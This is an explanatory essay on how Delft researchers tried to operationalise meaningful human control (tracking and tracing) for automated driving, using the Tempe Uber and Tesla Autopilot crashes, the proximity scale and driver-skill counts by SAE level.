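# Measuring human control over automated driving, and whether the metrics could be used for weapons

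## What are tracking and tracing, and why try to measure them?

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people stay in charge of machines that act on their own. The phrase began in the political debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, defined it by two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A machine satisfies tracking if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. It satisfies tracing if at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for what it does. Delft researchers have since tried to turn both conditions into scales, scores and equations for automated cars, so that an engineer or a vehicle authority could check how far a given car meets them.

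### A supervisor behind the wheel

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph. Uber had fitted it with experimental automation and put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and step in if necessary. A woman pushing a bicycle began to cross where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the automation detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, or about 110 metres away at that speed. It kept detecting her until impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the automation not to use emergency braking to soften a collision, and left that to the operator. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before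 impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

The operator was "in the loop", meaning that she had a place in the chain of operation and could have braked or steered at any moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this is not enough for control. Someone in the loop may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more. They may have too little information or too few options, like a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even someone whose actions make a real difference may lack the psychological capacity to respond well, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

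Psychological capacity is the weak point for people who supervise cars. *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) surveys the research on drivers whose only remaining task is to monitor. These drivers lose awareness of the situation, react late, and often fail to retake control properly in an emergency. The Tempe operator chose to look at her phone, but the drift of attention that the paper describes is not purely a choice, and Uber's last line of defence depended on the operator staying attentive.

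The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency, along with the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When blame is spread across several parties like this, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a bad outcome where it is unclear who was supposed to prevent it and who is morally and legally responsible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines it more strictly, as a case where no moral agent is responsible. The difference matters in Tempe because an inquiry can close the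 first kind of gap by establishing who was responsible, which is impossible if nobody was.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that blame requires some ability to predict and control, and that learning machines undermine both. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later separated four kinds of gap. The first concerns culpability, or who deserves blame. The second concerns moral accountability, which is people's capacity to understand and explain to others the behaviour of a system they are part of. The third concerns the same capacity in public officials who must answer to some forum. The fourth, a gap in active responsibility, exists whenever people cannot meet their obligations towards the system, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, an employer may create this gap on an operator's first day by asking them to stay alert for hours with nothing to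 do.

### Levels and domains

SAE, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues' summary of the scale's 2018 edition, the person in the driver's seat counts as driving up to level 2 and must supervise constantly, even if the car steers and brakes by itself. At level 3 the automation drives, but the person must take over when it asks. A level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within its operational design domain, the conditions (such as road type and weather) in which its automation is designed to work. Level 5 means full automation everywhere.

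The domain can matter in a lawsuit. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and looked for it. His car hit a parked SUV and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla maintained that the driver alone was to blame, but a federal judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*.

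Courts already put numbers on responsibility, but a jury assigns its percentages after the death, and they add up to 100 however much or little control anyone had. The Delft researchers wanted an assessment that someone could carry out before a car goes on the road.

### From weapons to a theory of responsibility

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces meaningful human control to the debate on autonomous weapons and to a 2013 text by Article 36, a campaign group. The group's principle was that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Governments liked the phrase, and Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. The principle was easy to agree on, partly because nobody had spelled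 out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to address this problem, because lawmakers could not derive rules from the principle and designers could not derive specifications.

They looked for an answer in the philosophy of free will, in a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for their actions even if prior causes fully explain those actions. In their view, responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts.

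The first part is that the mechanism behind a decision must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic might see a person in the street who needs rescue, accept that he ought to help, and still be unable to make himself go out. He recognises the reason, but his decision does not respond to it. The second part, ownership, is that the mechanism must be the agent's own, meaning that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on the coin, so she cannot blame it for the result.

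Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual human minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so that the same two requirements apply to the person and the machine together. Responsiveness to reasons became tracking, and ownership became tracing. Compatibilism suits this purpose because it does not base responsibility on a special power that only humans have, so handing a decision to a machine does not by itself remove responsibility.

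### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition is that a system must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. Because the response must be demonstrable and verifiable, it makes sense to try to measure it.

"Tracking" is a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was tracking snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A record of good results therefore cannot establish tracking, which depends on what the system would do if the situation changed.

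A system under meaningful human control must pass this test for both the facts and people's reasons. If there were children at a target, the system should recognise them, and if that gave the people in charge a reason to call off the attack, its behaviour should change accordingly. If the relevant reason is to avoid hitting people, the Tempe car fails on both counts. It did not recognise that the object ahead was a pedestrian, and its design gave it no way to trigger emergency braking when a collision was imminent.

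This condition deliberately leaves much open. The reasons must be human, but they may be those of a designer or a legislator rather than the person at the controls. The condition also does not set how reliably the system must respond to those reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that each purpose needs its own reasonable threshold. Meeting the condition does not guarantee good conduct either. The two describe a commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Because the weapon does what she wants for the reasons she has, they consider it to be under meaningful human control and her to be culpable.

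Engineers can improve tracking without changing the car. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still track the relevant reasons if the road authority gives it a lane without cyclists. For the driving project, the Delft group also broadened the notion of a reason to include all of a person's intentions, goals and plans, whether or not they matter morally. This makes reasons easier to find and list, but it also includes reasons that a car should ignore. Calvert and colleagues give the example of a driver who intends to run a stop sign because he is in a hurry to get home.

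### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of responsible action at that moment. We blame him anyway, because his responsibility traces back to the moment when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this familiar idea from one person at two times to many people around one machine. Their second condition requires at least one human in the system's design or use who

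- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose that programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Between them they have all the required understanding, but nobody who knows the danger also feels answerable for it. Tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to find a culprit afterwards.

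The two sides in the Benavides case are still disputing part (a). *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that, on appeal, the victims' side argues the Tesla driver was misled about how safe Autopilot was. The words "or is in a position to understand" make tracing awkward to measure, because a driver who never opened the manual fails a test of knowledge, yet was arguably in a position to know. In the later Delft work, Santoni de Sio and colleagues lean towards actual ability, asking how much practical skill and theoretical knowledge a controller has.

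### The Delft project and its three crashes

The project "Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems" ran at Delft from 2017 to 2021, funded at least in part by the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO). Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci worked on the philosophy, Daniël Heikoop and Marjan Hagenzieker on driver psychology, and Simeon Calvert and Bart van Arem on traffic engineering. The team discussed its work with car manufacturers, insurers, public authorities and the bodies that approve vehicles and license drivers. Its members use "automated driving system" to mean the people, traffic rules and infrastructure as well as the automation in the car.

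Part of the motive came from accidents. Calvert and colleagues examined the Tempe crash and two others, both involving Teslas on Autopilot. In Florida in 2016, a car failed to detect a tractor-trailer, and its driver died. In California in 2018, a car ran into a parked police vehicle. They argue that tracking failed in all three cases because the car did not brake or swerve suitably, as anyone's moral or legal reasons would have demanded. On tracing, they doubt that the drivers could properly judge either the automation or their own ability to step in, as part (a) requires. The manufacturers clearly knew the limits of their products, since they published warnings about them, but many companies used those warnings to shield themselves from blame, which counts against part (b). The problem is similar to that of the programmers and the commanders. Calvert and colleagues call the result a "gap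 in control" and extend the finding to SAE levels 1 to 3 in general.

Three crashes are weak evidence for that. The review relied partly on preliminary reports and, for the California crash, on police statements in the press, and it could not establish what two of the three drivers were doing. It also looked only at cars that crashed, though it acknowledges that an accident need not mean a loss of control. The conclusion about drivers' limits is better supported, because it rests on a separate body of experiments. The conclusion about tracking is weaker, because whether tracking failed depends on whose reasons one picks. Uber had decided that its car should not perform emergency braking, and the car behaved accordingly, so it tracked Uber's reasons very well. The project's first instrument, the proximity scale, is an attempt to order people and their reasons.

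### Degrees of control and kinds of number

The accident review gave yes-or-no verdicts, but elsewhere the group insists that control is "not binary". According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, a system can respond to reasons more or less well, a person can understand it more or less well, and several people can have different degrees of control over it. If that is right, a scale suits the subject better than a pass mark. The theory does not set a pass mark either. They write that how much control a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible depends on further philosophical, cultural and social questions.

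They also warn against expecting too much of the numbers. Engineers need criteria as close to measurable as possible, but notions such as responsibility are "destined to maintain a qualitative element". That caution matters when reading this project's scores, especially because its instruments produce different kinds of numbers.

An ordering shows only which items come before others. The proximity scale ranks a driver's intention to brake as closer to the car's behaviour than a society's norms are, but it doesn't specify how much closer. A rating scale, such as the evaluation cascade (the project's scoring table for tracing), attaches numbers to judgements. An assessor might rate a driver's understanding 2 out of 5, for example. A 4 is better than a 2, but it isn't necessarily twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, so sums and averages of ratings need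 separate justification. A measured quantity has a unit, and its differences and ratios are meaningful. For example, 5.6 seconds of warning is exactly twice 2.8 seconds.

This last kind of precision does not prove validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. The NTSB could time the Tempe operator's steering to a hundredth of a second, but that timing does not measure how well she understood the car she was supervising.

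## Whose reasons should a vehicle follow, and how does the proximity scale order them?

Whether tracking failed in Tempe depends on whose reasons one picks, so assessing tracking first requires a way to list and order the candidate reasons. For this purpose, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, proposed the proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they bear on what the vehicle does. They based it on a model that traffic psychologists use to describe driving and on philosophers' work on intentions.

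### Michon's three levels of driving

John Michon's 1985 model divides driving into three levels. At the operational level, a driver uses the controls to keep the car stable, and at the tactical level she interacts safely with her surroundings and other vehicles, as Salvucci explains in *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006). At the strategic level, she plans. Going home by the motorway is a strategic choice, overtaking a lorry is tactical, and turning the wheel a few degrees is operational. The higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones.

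Mecacci and Santoni de Sio derive an engineer's notion of control from this model. A person controls a car to the extent that the car responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations. This notion suits partial automation well, because one can describe the machine as taking over the two lower levels, manoeuvres and operations, while the driver keeps the strategic one.

They also think the model's standard for control is too low. A passenger who types in an address counts as being in control, even if she has no idea how the car will get there and could not correct it. The model also applies equally to people and machines. Software that steers has operational control, and the model does not distinguish a controller who can bear responsibility from one that cannot.

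Tracking requires a car to respond to human reasons, which may belong to people who are nowhere near it. A traffic light reflects the intentions of whoever designed the junction, and a speed limit reflects those of a legislature, so a car that responds to them is responding to those people. A more automated car could therefore be under more human control, provided it responds to the right people's reasons. Michon's model leaves out most of these people because it describes only the driver.

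### From an intention to brake to a society's norms

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw on the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe observed in 1957 that some intentions are closer to action than others. I may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to see a film tonight without having done anything about it yet. Philosophers call immediate intentions proximal and distant ones distal. Michael Bratman later studied distal intentions, which belong to larger plans. They help us coordinate our activities with other people's, and we do not constantly reconsider them. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms, which are more distant still, are also reasons for action because they structure our intentions much as plans do.

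One movement can have many correct explanations. A car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving the motorway because she plans to go home, and she is going home because she wants an early night so that she can work well tomorrow. Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, since we can stretch or squeeze the explanation.

Michon's operational tasks correspond to proximal intentions and his strategic tasks to distal ones. Adding norms and values beyond the driver's plans gives the full scale:

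| Position | Kind of reason | Typical holder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distal | Values and norms | Society, government | Drivers must help the victims of a crash |
| Between | Plans | Driver or passenger | Get home safely tonight |
| Most proximal | Immediate intentions | Driver | Brake now |

The scale is continuous, and its inventors accept that people may divide it into more or fewer classes for different purposes. A reason's position depends on time and complexity. Distal reasons usually come earlier, and they affect behaviour only through simpler reasons. For example, a plan to go home breaks down into taking a certain road, which breaks down into braking, steering right and accelerating. A person can also plan to go home without intending any of these steps, as when taking the train.

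The proximity scale orders reasons only by their relative distance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, with a delay of around 14 minutes. The intention to steer is still the most proximal reason, because the delay makes all the reasons more distant by the same amount.

But time and complexity can give conflicting orderings. A speed limit may be decades old and very simple, while a passenger's plan for an evening of errands may be ten minutes old and complicated, so it is unclear which is more distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly, as Veluwenkamp (2022) remarks, so two careful assessors could order the same reasons differently.

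### The dual-mode car

The main example is the dual-mode car, which a person can either drive or hand over to automation, such as the Tesla in the fatal Florida crash of 2016. If we consider only the driver's proximal reasons, the Tesla did very well. It steered right when a competent driver meant to steer right, and it gave back control when he touched the wheel or pedals. It would also have stopped before the collision if he had braked soon enough.

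This verdict would be fair for an old-fashioned car. But when a car drives itself for long stretches, the driver also relies on it to carry out intentions that he is no longer carrying out himself. The Florida driver intended to leave the steering to the car, as he showed by not touching the controls for a long time, and to arrive alive. When these intentions conflicted, the Tesla followed the first, proximal one and failed to carry out the second, distal one.

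Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find two failures here. The car did not perceive the lorry crossing its path. Earlier, it had failed to detect that the driver was in no state to intervene, so it did not keep him safe in another way, such as by slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings. A car could therefore track human reasons better without better vision, by responding sensibly to an absent-minded driver. They conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons.

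The example also shows how much an assessor has to assume. A pedal sensor can record an intention to brake, but nothing in the car recorded the driver's intention to survive. We attribute it to him because nearly everyone has it. That assumption is safe enough, but an assessor who had to guess whether a driver cared more about arriving early or saving fuel would often be wrong.

### Lucy and John

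An ordering does not tell a car what to do when reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio supply an example of a policy that would, in two rules:

1. Follow a proximal reason unless a more distal one conflicts with it.
2. Of the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Two fictional drivers, whose cars are more capable than any real one, serve as test cases for the scale. Lucy drives home by hand on a foggy winter night because she dislikes the autopilot. The car lets her because no reason more distal than hers forbids it. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the same rules would have prevented her from driving by hand. Then she fails to see a wrecked car in her lane. Her intention to drive straight on now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck.

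Her neighbour John reaches the same spot with his car on autopilot. He knows that he should stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over, places an emergency call and tells him to get out and help. John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go home both conflict with the duty to rescue. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank that duty as less proximal than either, but once those two are ruled out, it is the most proximal reason left.

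They leave policymakers to decide whether cars should treat people like John this way, and do not advocate it themselves. Policymakers may reasonably disagree, and a different policy could favour the driver's freedom.

Their policy is also blunt, because the more distal reason always wins, however trivial. Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow street with a solid white line, and a driver behind it plans to get home. The traffic rule against crossing the line is more distal than her plan, so her car waits until someone tows the van away. If two drivers both intend to enter the same gap, their reasons are equally proximal, and the rules don't determine who goes first.

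### Adding the vehicle and the road

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking is a property of the whole driving system, so even if no car understands reasons well enough to notice such conflicts, people or well-designed equipment elsewhere in the system can make it respond to them. A speed bump, for example, makes cars respond to residents' wish for slow traffic, although neither the bump nor the car understands that wish.

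Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, add this idea to the diagram. They point out that the original covered only humans, not the vehicle or the infrastructure. Their "integrated system proximity framework" keeps the line from distal to proximal but gives it three layers. Each layer has its own reasons and "system control components", the people or devices that influence what happens on the road.

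| Layer | Distal reasons | Proximal reasons | Control components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Norms and values | The driver's intentions | Drivers, designers, policymakers |
| Vehicle | Operational design domain, vehicle legislation | What the control software optimises, and within what limits | Automated driving software, driver assistance, wireless links |
| Infrastructure | Road design, standards of support for automated driving | What the digital infrastructure optimises, and within what limits | Traffic management centres, signals, signs, road markings |

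The reasons a vehicle follows belong to people, who embed them in it. For example, a manufacturer may restrict an automated function to motorways because the function cannot cope with cyclists.

The framework also shows both conditions of meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, on one diagram. Tracking arrows run from the control components in every layer to the human reasons they should respect. Tracing arrows run from the humans to the vehicle and the infrastructure, whose abilities the humans must understand. For a traffic signal, an assessor could ask whose reasons it serves, and who both understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

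Calvert and colleagues admit that the position of some components on the proximity scale is "open to discussion", and they consider the exact location unimportant. For instance, they put the physical state of the road at the distal end, although a pothole can throw a car off course immediately. This imprecision is acceptable when the scale is used to guide designers, but it would be a serious weakness if the scale were used to measure control.

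A second diagram shows how control can improve over time. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the automation learns from experience, for example by keeping a larger distance after a near miss. In "explicit distal updating", someone outside the car changes it or trains the driver. A regulator and a manufacturer can make a car follow society's reasons in this way. At the end of 2020, Tesla began to allow video games on the central screen while its cars were moving. It said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing. After media criticism, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation in late 2021 covering more than half a million cars, and Tesla disabled the games in moving vehicles within a week.

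The chapter also contains what looks like an equation:

Reasons(automation) → Reasons(human) + *b*

Here *b* is a safety buffer for any mismatch between the two sets of reasons, such as extra time for a driver to take over or a request for confirmation. The formula expresses a sensible design aim, but it can't be used for calculation because reasons have no unit, so extra time measured in seconds can't be added to them.

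### An order without numbers

The proximity scale orders reasons but does not assign them numbers or weights, or provide a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that proximity is "not meant to be an absolute value", although their references to a "proximity value" and the need for a "unit of measure" could confuse readers.

The proximity scale ranks reasons by distance, but a numerical score also needs weights that reflect their importance, and these have to come from somewhere else. Suppose a car follows its driver's intention to accelerate and her plan to get home, but breaks the speed limit. If an assessor weights the three reasons 1, 2 and 3, from proximal to distal, the car scores 3 out of 6, or 50%. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 keep the same order, but the car then scores 11 out of 111, or about 10%. An assessor who believes that closer reasons should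 count for more could reverse the weights to 3, 2 and 1, which gives a score of 83%. A score based on a military chain of command would have the same problem, whatever the order of the people in it.

The scale gives assessors a checklist of reasons to consider. For the Tempe crash, it puts the operator's wish to avoid a collision near the proximal end, Uber's decision against automatic emergency braking further out, and society's norm against killing pedestrians further still. An assessor who had checked only whether the car followed Uber's decision would see that they had left out the operator's wish and society's norm. Whether that norm should override Uber's decision is a moral question, to be answered by a policy like the two rules above.

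### Reasons that move people and reasons that ought to

Veluwenkamp agrees that the scale is useful but objects that its inventors never settled whether it orders motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The two can differ anywhere on the scale, since a life plan can be based on a mistake as easily as an intention to turn left can.

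Delft researchers generally write about intentions, plans and goals, which lie close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because it came from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which was meant to explain why some people are not in control of what they do. An addict acts on motivating reasons, because she craves the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy the craving. But she cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control.

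The Delft side can reasonably reply that designers need reasons they can identify, and that they can find out what people intend. The scale also includes laws and moral norms, which can correct a driver's worse motives. The driver who wants to run a stop sign has a proximal intention that conflicts with traffic law, and under the two rules his car would stop. This works as long as the distal reasons are good. In a town where everyone thinks it normal to speed past the school, the local norm would make matters worse.

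A philosophical reply draws on reasons internalism, the view that what people ought to do always depends on their motivations. Veluwenkamp points out that some internalists mean the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions. On their version, a car that tracked people's actual intentions would still be tracking the wrong thing.

Veluwenkamp's own proposal faces the opposite problem. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The facts count heavily against the trip, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could answer that a passenger's right to choose his destination is itself a normative reason, but somebody would then have to decide how much it counts. Kozlovski discusses a possible solution, a "moral operational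 design domain" that would fix in advance which moral questions a car deals with and could exclude the choice of destination.

The ambiguity can completely change a car's tracking score. Suppose a driver intends to change lanes and believes the next lane is clear, but a motorcyclist is in it. If the car changes lanes, it gets a perfect score against her intention but a zero against the facts. An assessor can collect intentions by asking drivers or recording what they do, but the resulting score measures how well the car obeys the driver. To score the car against normative reasons, the assessor needs a defensible account of what the situation required, which sensors don't provide.

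Veluwenkamp also questions whether tracking can identify who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hope that identifying whose reasons a system tracks will help to determine who controls it. But according to classical utilitarianism, if a trip would increase happiness, that is a reason for everybody equally. No set of moral reasons then belongs to the operator rather than the designer, so tracking cannot show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to determine responsibility by tracing alone. If he is right, a high tracking score for "the driver's reasons" does not measure the driver's share of the blame.

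### When the reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski objects that reasons may fail to determine what a system should do, even when an assessor has found all the relevant ones and knows that they are good. He borrows an example from Raz of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. More information or computing power does not remove this problem, which Kozlovski calls reasons underdetermination and considers widespread.

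Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale could resolve such cases only if each reason had a numerical value, which would mean inventing a unit that may not exist. He gives the example of an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages. The officer might negotiate or punish, and must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to assign a weight to every consideration and calculate the ideal response.

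This is an uncharitable reading of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. They disclaim absolute values, and applying their two rules only requires knowing which of two reasons is more distal. But the rules still don't work as a way of making decisions. Justice and reconciliation are both values, so the rules may not separate them. Even if one were slightly more distal, that would be a poor reason for the officer to prefer it.

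A more promising approach is to weaken the requirement for tracking. In Raz's view, reasons often make several options eligible without determining which one to choose. A car could then count as tracking reasons if it chose any eligible option. Kozlovski partly accepts this for blame, where what matters most is that the system did not act on clearly bad reasons, but he thinks justifying a choice requires more. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, the doctor cannot explain the decision by citing A's age when other factors favoured patient B. Underdetermination therefore affects tracing too, because a person can know which factors a system used and still not understand why it recommended one patient over the other.

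Kozlovski mentions three ways to proceed and leaves their development to future research. Designers could choose one precise definition of a vague standard. A person could commit to one option, which, according to the philosopher Ruth Chang, would create a new reason for it. Or the system could make no recommendation, which would make it much less useful if such cases are common.

An automated car might save its passenger six minutes by taking a quiet residential street, or avoid disturbing the residents by staying on the main road. An assessor can reasonably accept both routes and fail a car that cuts across a playground. But to score one route 0.8 and the other 0.7, the assessor would have to decide how many minutes of the passenger's time the residents' quiet is worth, and a different reasonable answer could reverse the ranking. A computed tracking score is therefore most defensible when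 it separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, because its ranking of the acceptable options partly reflects the assessor's choice of weights.

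## How are drivers and other responsible people scored?

Tracing requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it, so measuring it means assessing people. The Delft researchers developed two instruments that help with this. The first is a count of the abilities a driver needs at each SAE level. The second is the evaluation cascade, a table for rating drivers, designers and anyone else who might be in control.

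### Skills, rules and knowledge

The count comes from Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*. They sorted driving behaviour into three types that the engineer Jens Rasmussen described in 1983:

- Skill-based behaviour needs no conscious attention. Most experienced drivers change gear this way.
- Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure that the person has learned and can recall, such as who goes first at a junction.
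- Knowledge-based behaviour is what people fall back on in unfamiliar situations. They have to work out a response from their goals and from bits of earlier experience, as a driver does the first time her car skids.

The same action can change type. Steps that a learner takes carefully become a skill with practice, but a driver who doesn't use that skill for long enough has to work the steps out again.

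The baseline is someone who has just passed a driving test in Europe, since every licensed driver should be able to do at least as much. Heikoop and colleagues took 128 skills from a 2006 document by CIECA, an international association of driver-testing authorities, on assessing test candidates. The skills range from checking the oil to merging into traffic. The rules came from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which contains 151 main rules for drivers, or 254 counting subrules separately.

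Nobody had drawn up such a list for knowledge-based behaviour. Heikoop and colleagues reasoned that advanced driving courses prepare people for unfamiliar situations, so they compiled 65 items from descriptions of European courses, such as handling a car that oversteers or choosing between braking and swerving. This list is the weakest part of the baseline. They checked that courses teach each item, but they took some of the detail from driving-advice websites and used a wiki as their source for "predictive steering".

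The table shows how many of these behaviours a newly licensed driver needs at each level. A range means the number depends on the car's equipment or on where its automation works. The question marks are Heikoop and colleagues' own.

| Behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 127–114 | 114 | 114–43 | 40–0? | 39–0? |
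| Rule-based | 254 | 255–250 | 250 | 250–66 | 51–29? | 29–0? |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 81–34? | 0–? | 0? |

At level 1, automatic emergency braking replaces one skill, while adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, replaces several. The number of rules can even rise by one, because Heikoop and colleagues counted SAE's definition of the level as a rule the driver has to follow.

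At level 2 the driver needs 14 fewer skills and 4 fewer rules than at level 0, but 16 more items of knowledge. She now has to coordinate with the automation, understand which tasks are still hers, and judge when she can safely do something else. The total of the three rows barely changes, from 447 at level 0 to 445 at level 2, so it doesn't reflect her move from driving the car to supervising it.

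### The driver as fallback

The ranges are widest at level 3. If the automation only works in traffic jams, the driver does everything else herself and needs as many skills and rules as at level 2. If it works nearly everywhere, she still needs 43 skills, such as checking the tyres and cleaning the windows, and must follow 66 rules, including those on registering and loading the car. Three more rules apply if there is an accident.

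But a level 3 driver must also take over when the car signals her to. She then needs all 128 skills, including 85 that the car had been using in her place. Heikoop and colleagues mark this in their table with a heavy line after level 3. Through level 3, SAE's definitions assume that the person can drive as if the car had no automation.

They think this assumption is misplaced, for a reason the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in her 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Automation deprives operators of practice, but they still have to step in when something goes wrong. A driver who used to merge without thinking may have to work out quickly how to do it when the car returns control to her. She could keep her skills fresh by driving manually, but that defeats the purpose of buying the automation.

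This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on the numbers. The difference between 43 and 128 indicates how much a driver might stop practising, but not how quickly her skills would fade or whether she would fail to take over. Heikoop and colleagues describe a mismatch between the supply of driver behaviour and the demand for it, but they counted only the demand and inferred the supply from what a new driver should know and from other people's research on skill loss.

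The count also shows that driver assistance starts with accelerating and braking, which people already do well, and leaves the harder tasks for later. Heikoop and colleagues suggest starting instead with tasks that people are bad at, such as parallel parking. They concede that tasks that are hard for drivers are often hard to program too.

For tracing, they conclude that responsibility should move away from the driver as automation increases, perhaps to designers or to operators in a control room. Their table gives a reason to doubt that the driver of a level 3 car meets the tracing condition, but it doesn't support moving responsibility to designers or operators, because it contains nothing about what these people know.

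### What the count leaves out

Every item counts as one, so a car that took over ten routine checks, such as checking the oil, would appear to change the driver's job ten times as much as a car that took over emergency braking. The totals also depend on how finely one divides the items. If Heikoop and colleagues had counted only the main rules of the Vienna Convention, the baseline would have had 151 rules instead of 254. They acknowledge the lack of weights and suggest weighting each task by its importance or frequency. Someone would then have to choose the weights, as with a score based on the proximity scale.

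The researchers had hoped to base all 18 cells on published research, but there was very little beyond level 0. They found two loosely related studies on how automation affects drivers' skills as a whole, and one on rules. So they took eight driver assistance systems on the market and worked out which behaviours each replaced. From level 3 upwards, they mostly reasoned from SAE's definitions. They did not test the framework on drivers, which they list as a limitation.

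Some of Heikoop and colleagues' remarks on level 4 are out of date. In 2019 they wrote that no consumer vehicles existed at levels 4 and 5, and they treated the effects on people as speculation. Companies such as Waymo have since opened taxi services with nobody in the driver's seat. Heikoop and colleagues wondered whether people would still own cars, and so whether they would still need to check them before a trip. A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't need to, which corresponds to the zero at the bottom of their range for skills. But someone at the company still has to check the tyres, and the table has no row for that person. They also expected such cars to be confined to strict operational design domains for the foreseeable future, which has held up better, since these taxis serve defined areas.

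### Eleven driving examiners

The Delft group also consulted 11 Dutch driving examiners, who discussed how to put meaningful human control into practice in a focus group summarised by Santoni de Sio and colleagues. The examiners objected to how manufacturers were bringing driver assistance to market, because nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that buyers understood what their cars could do.

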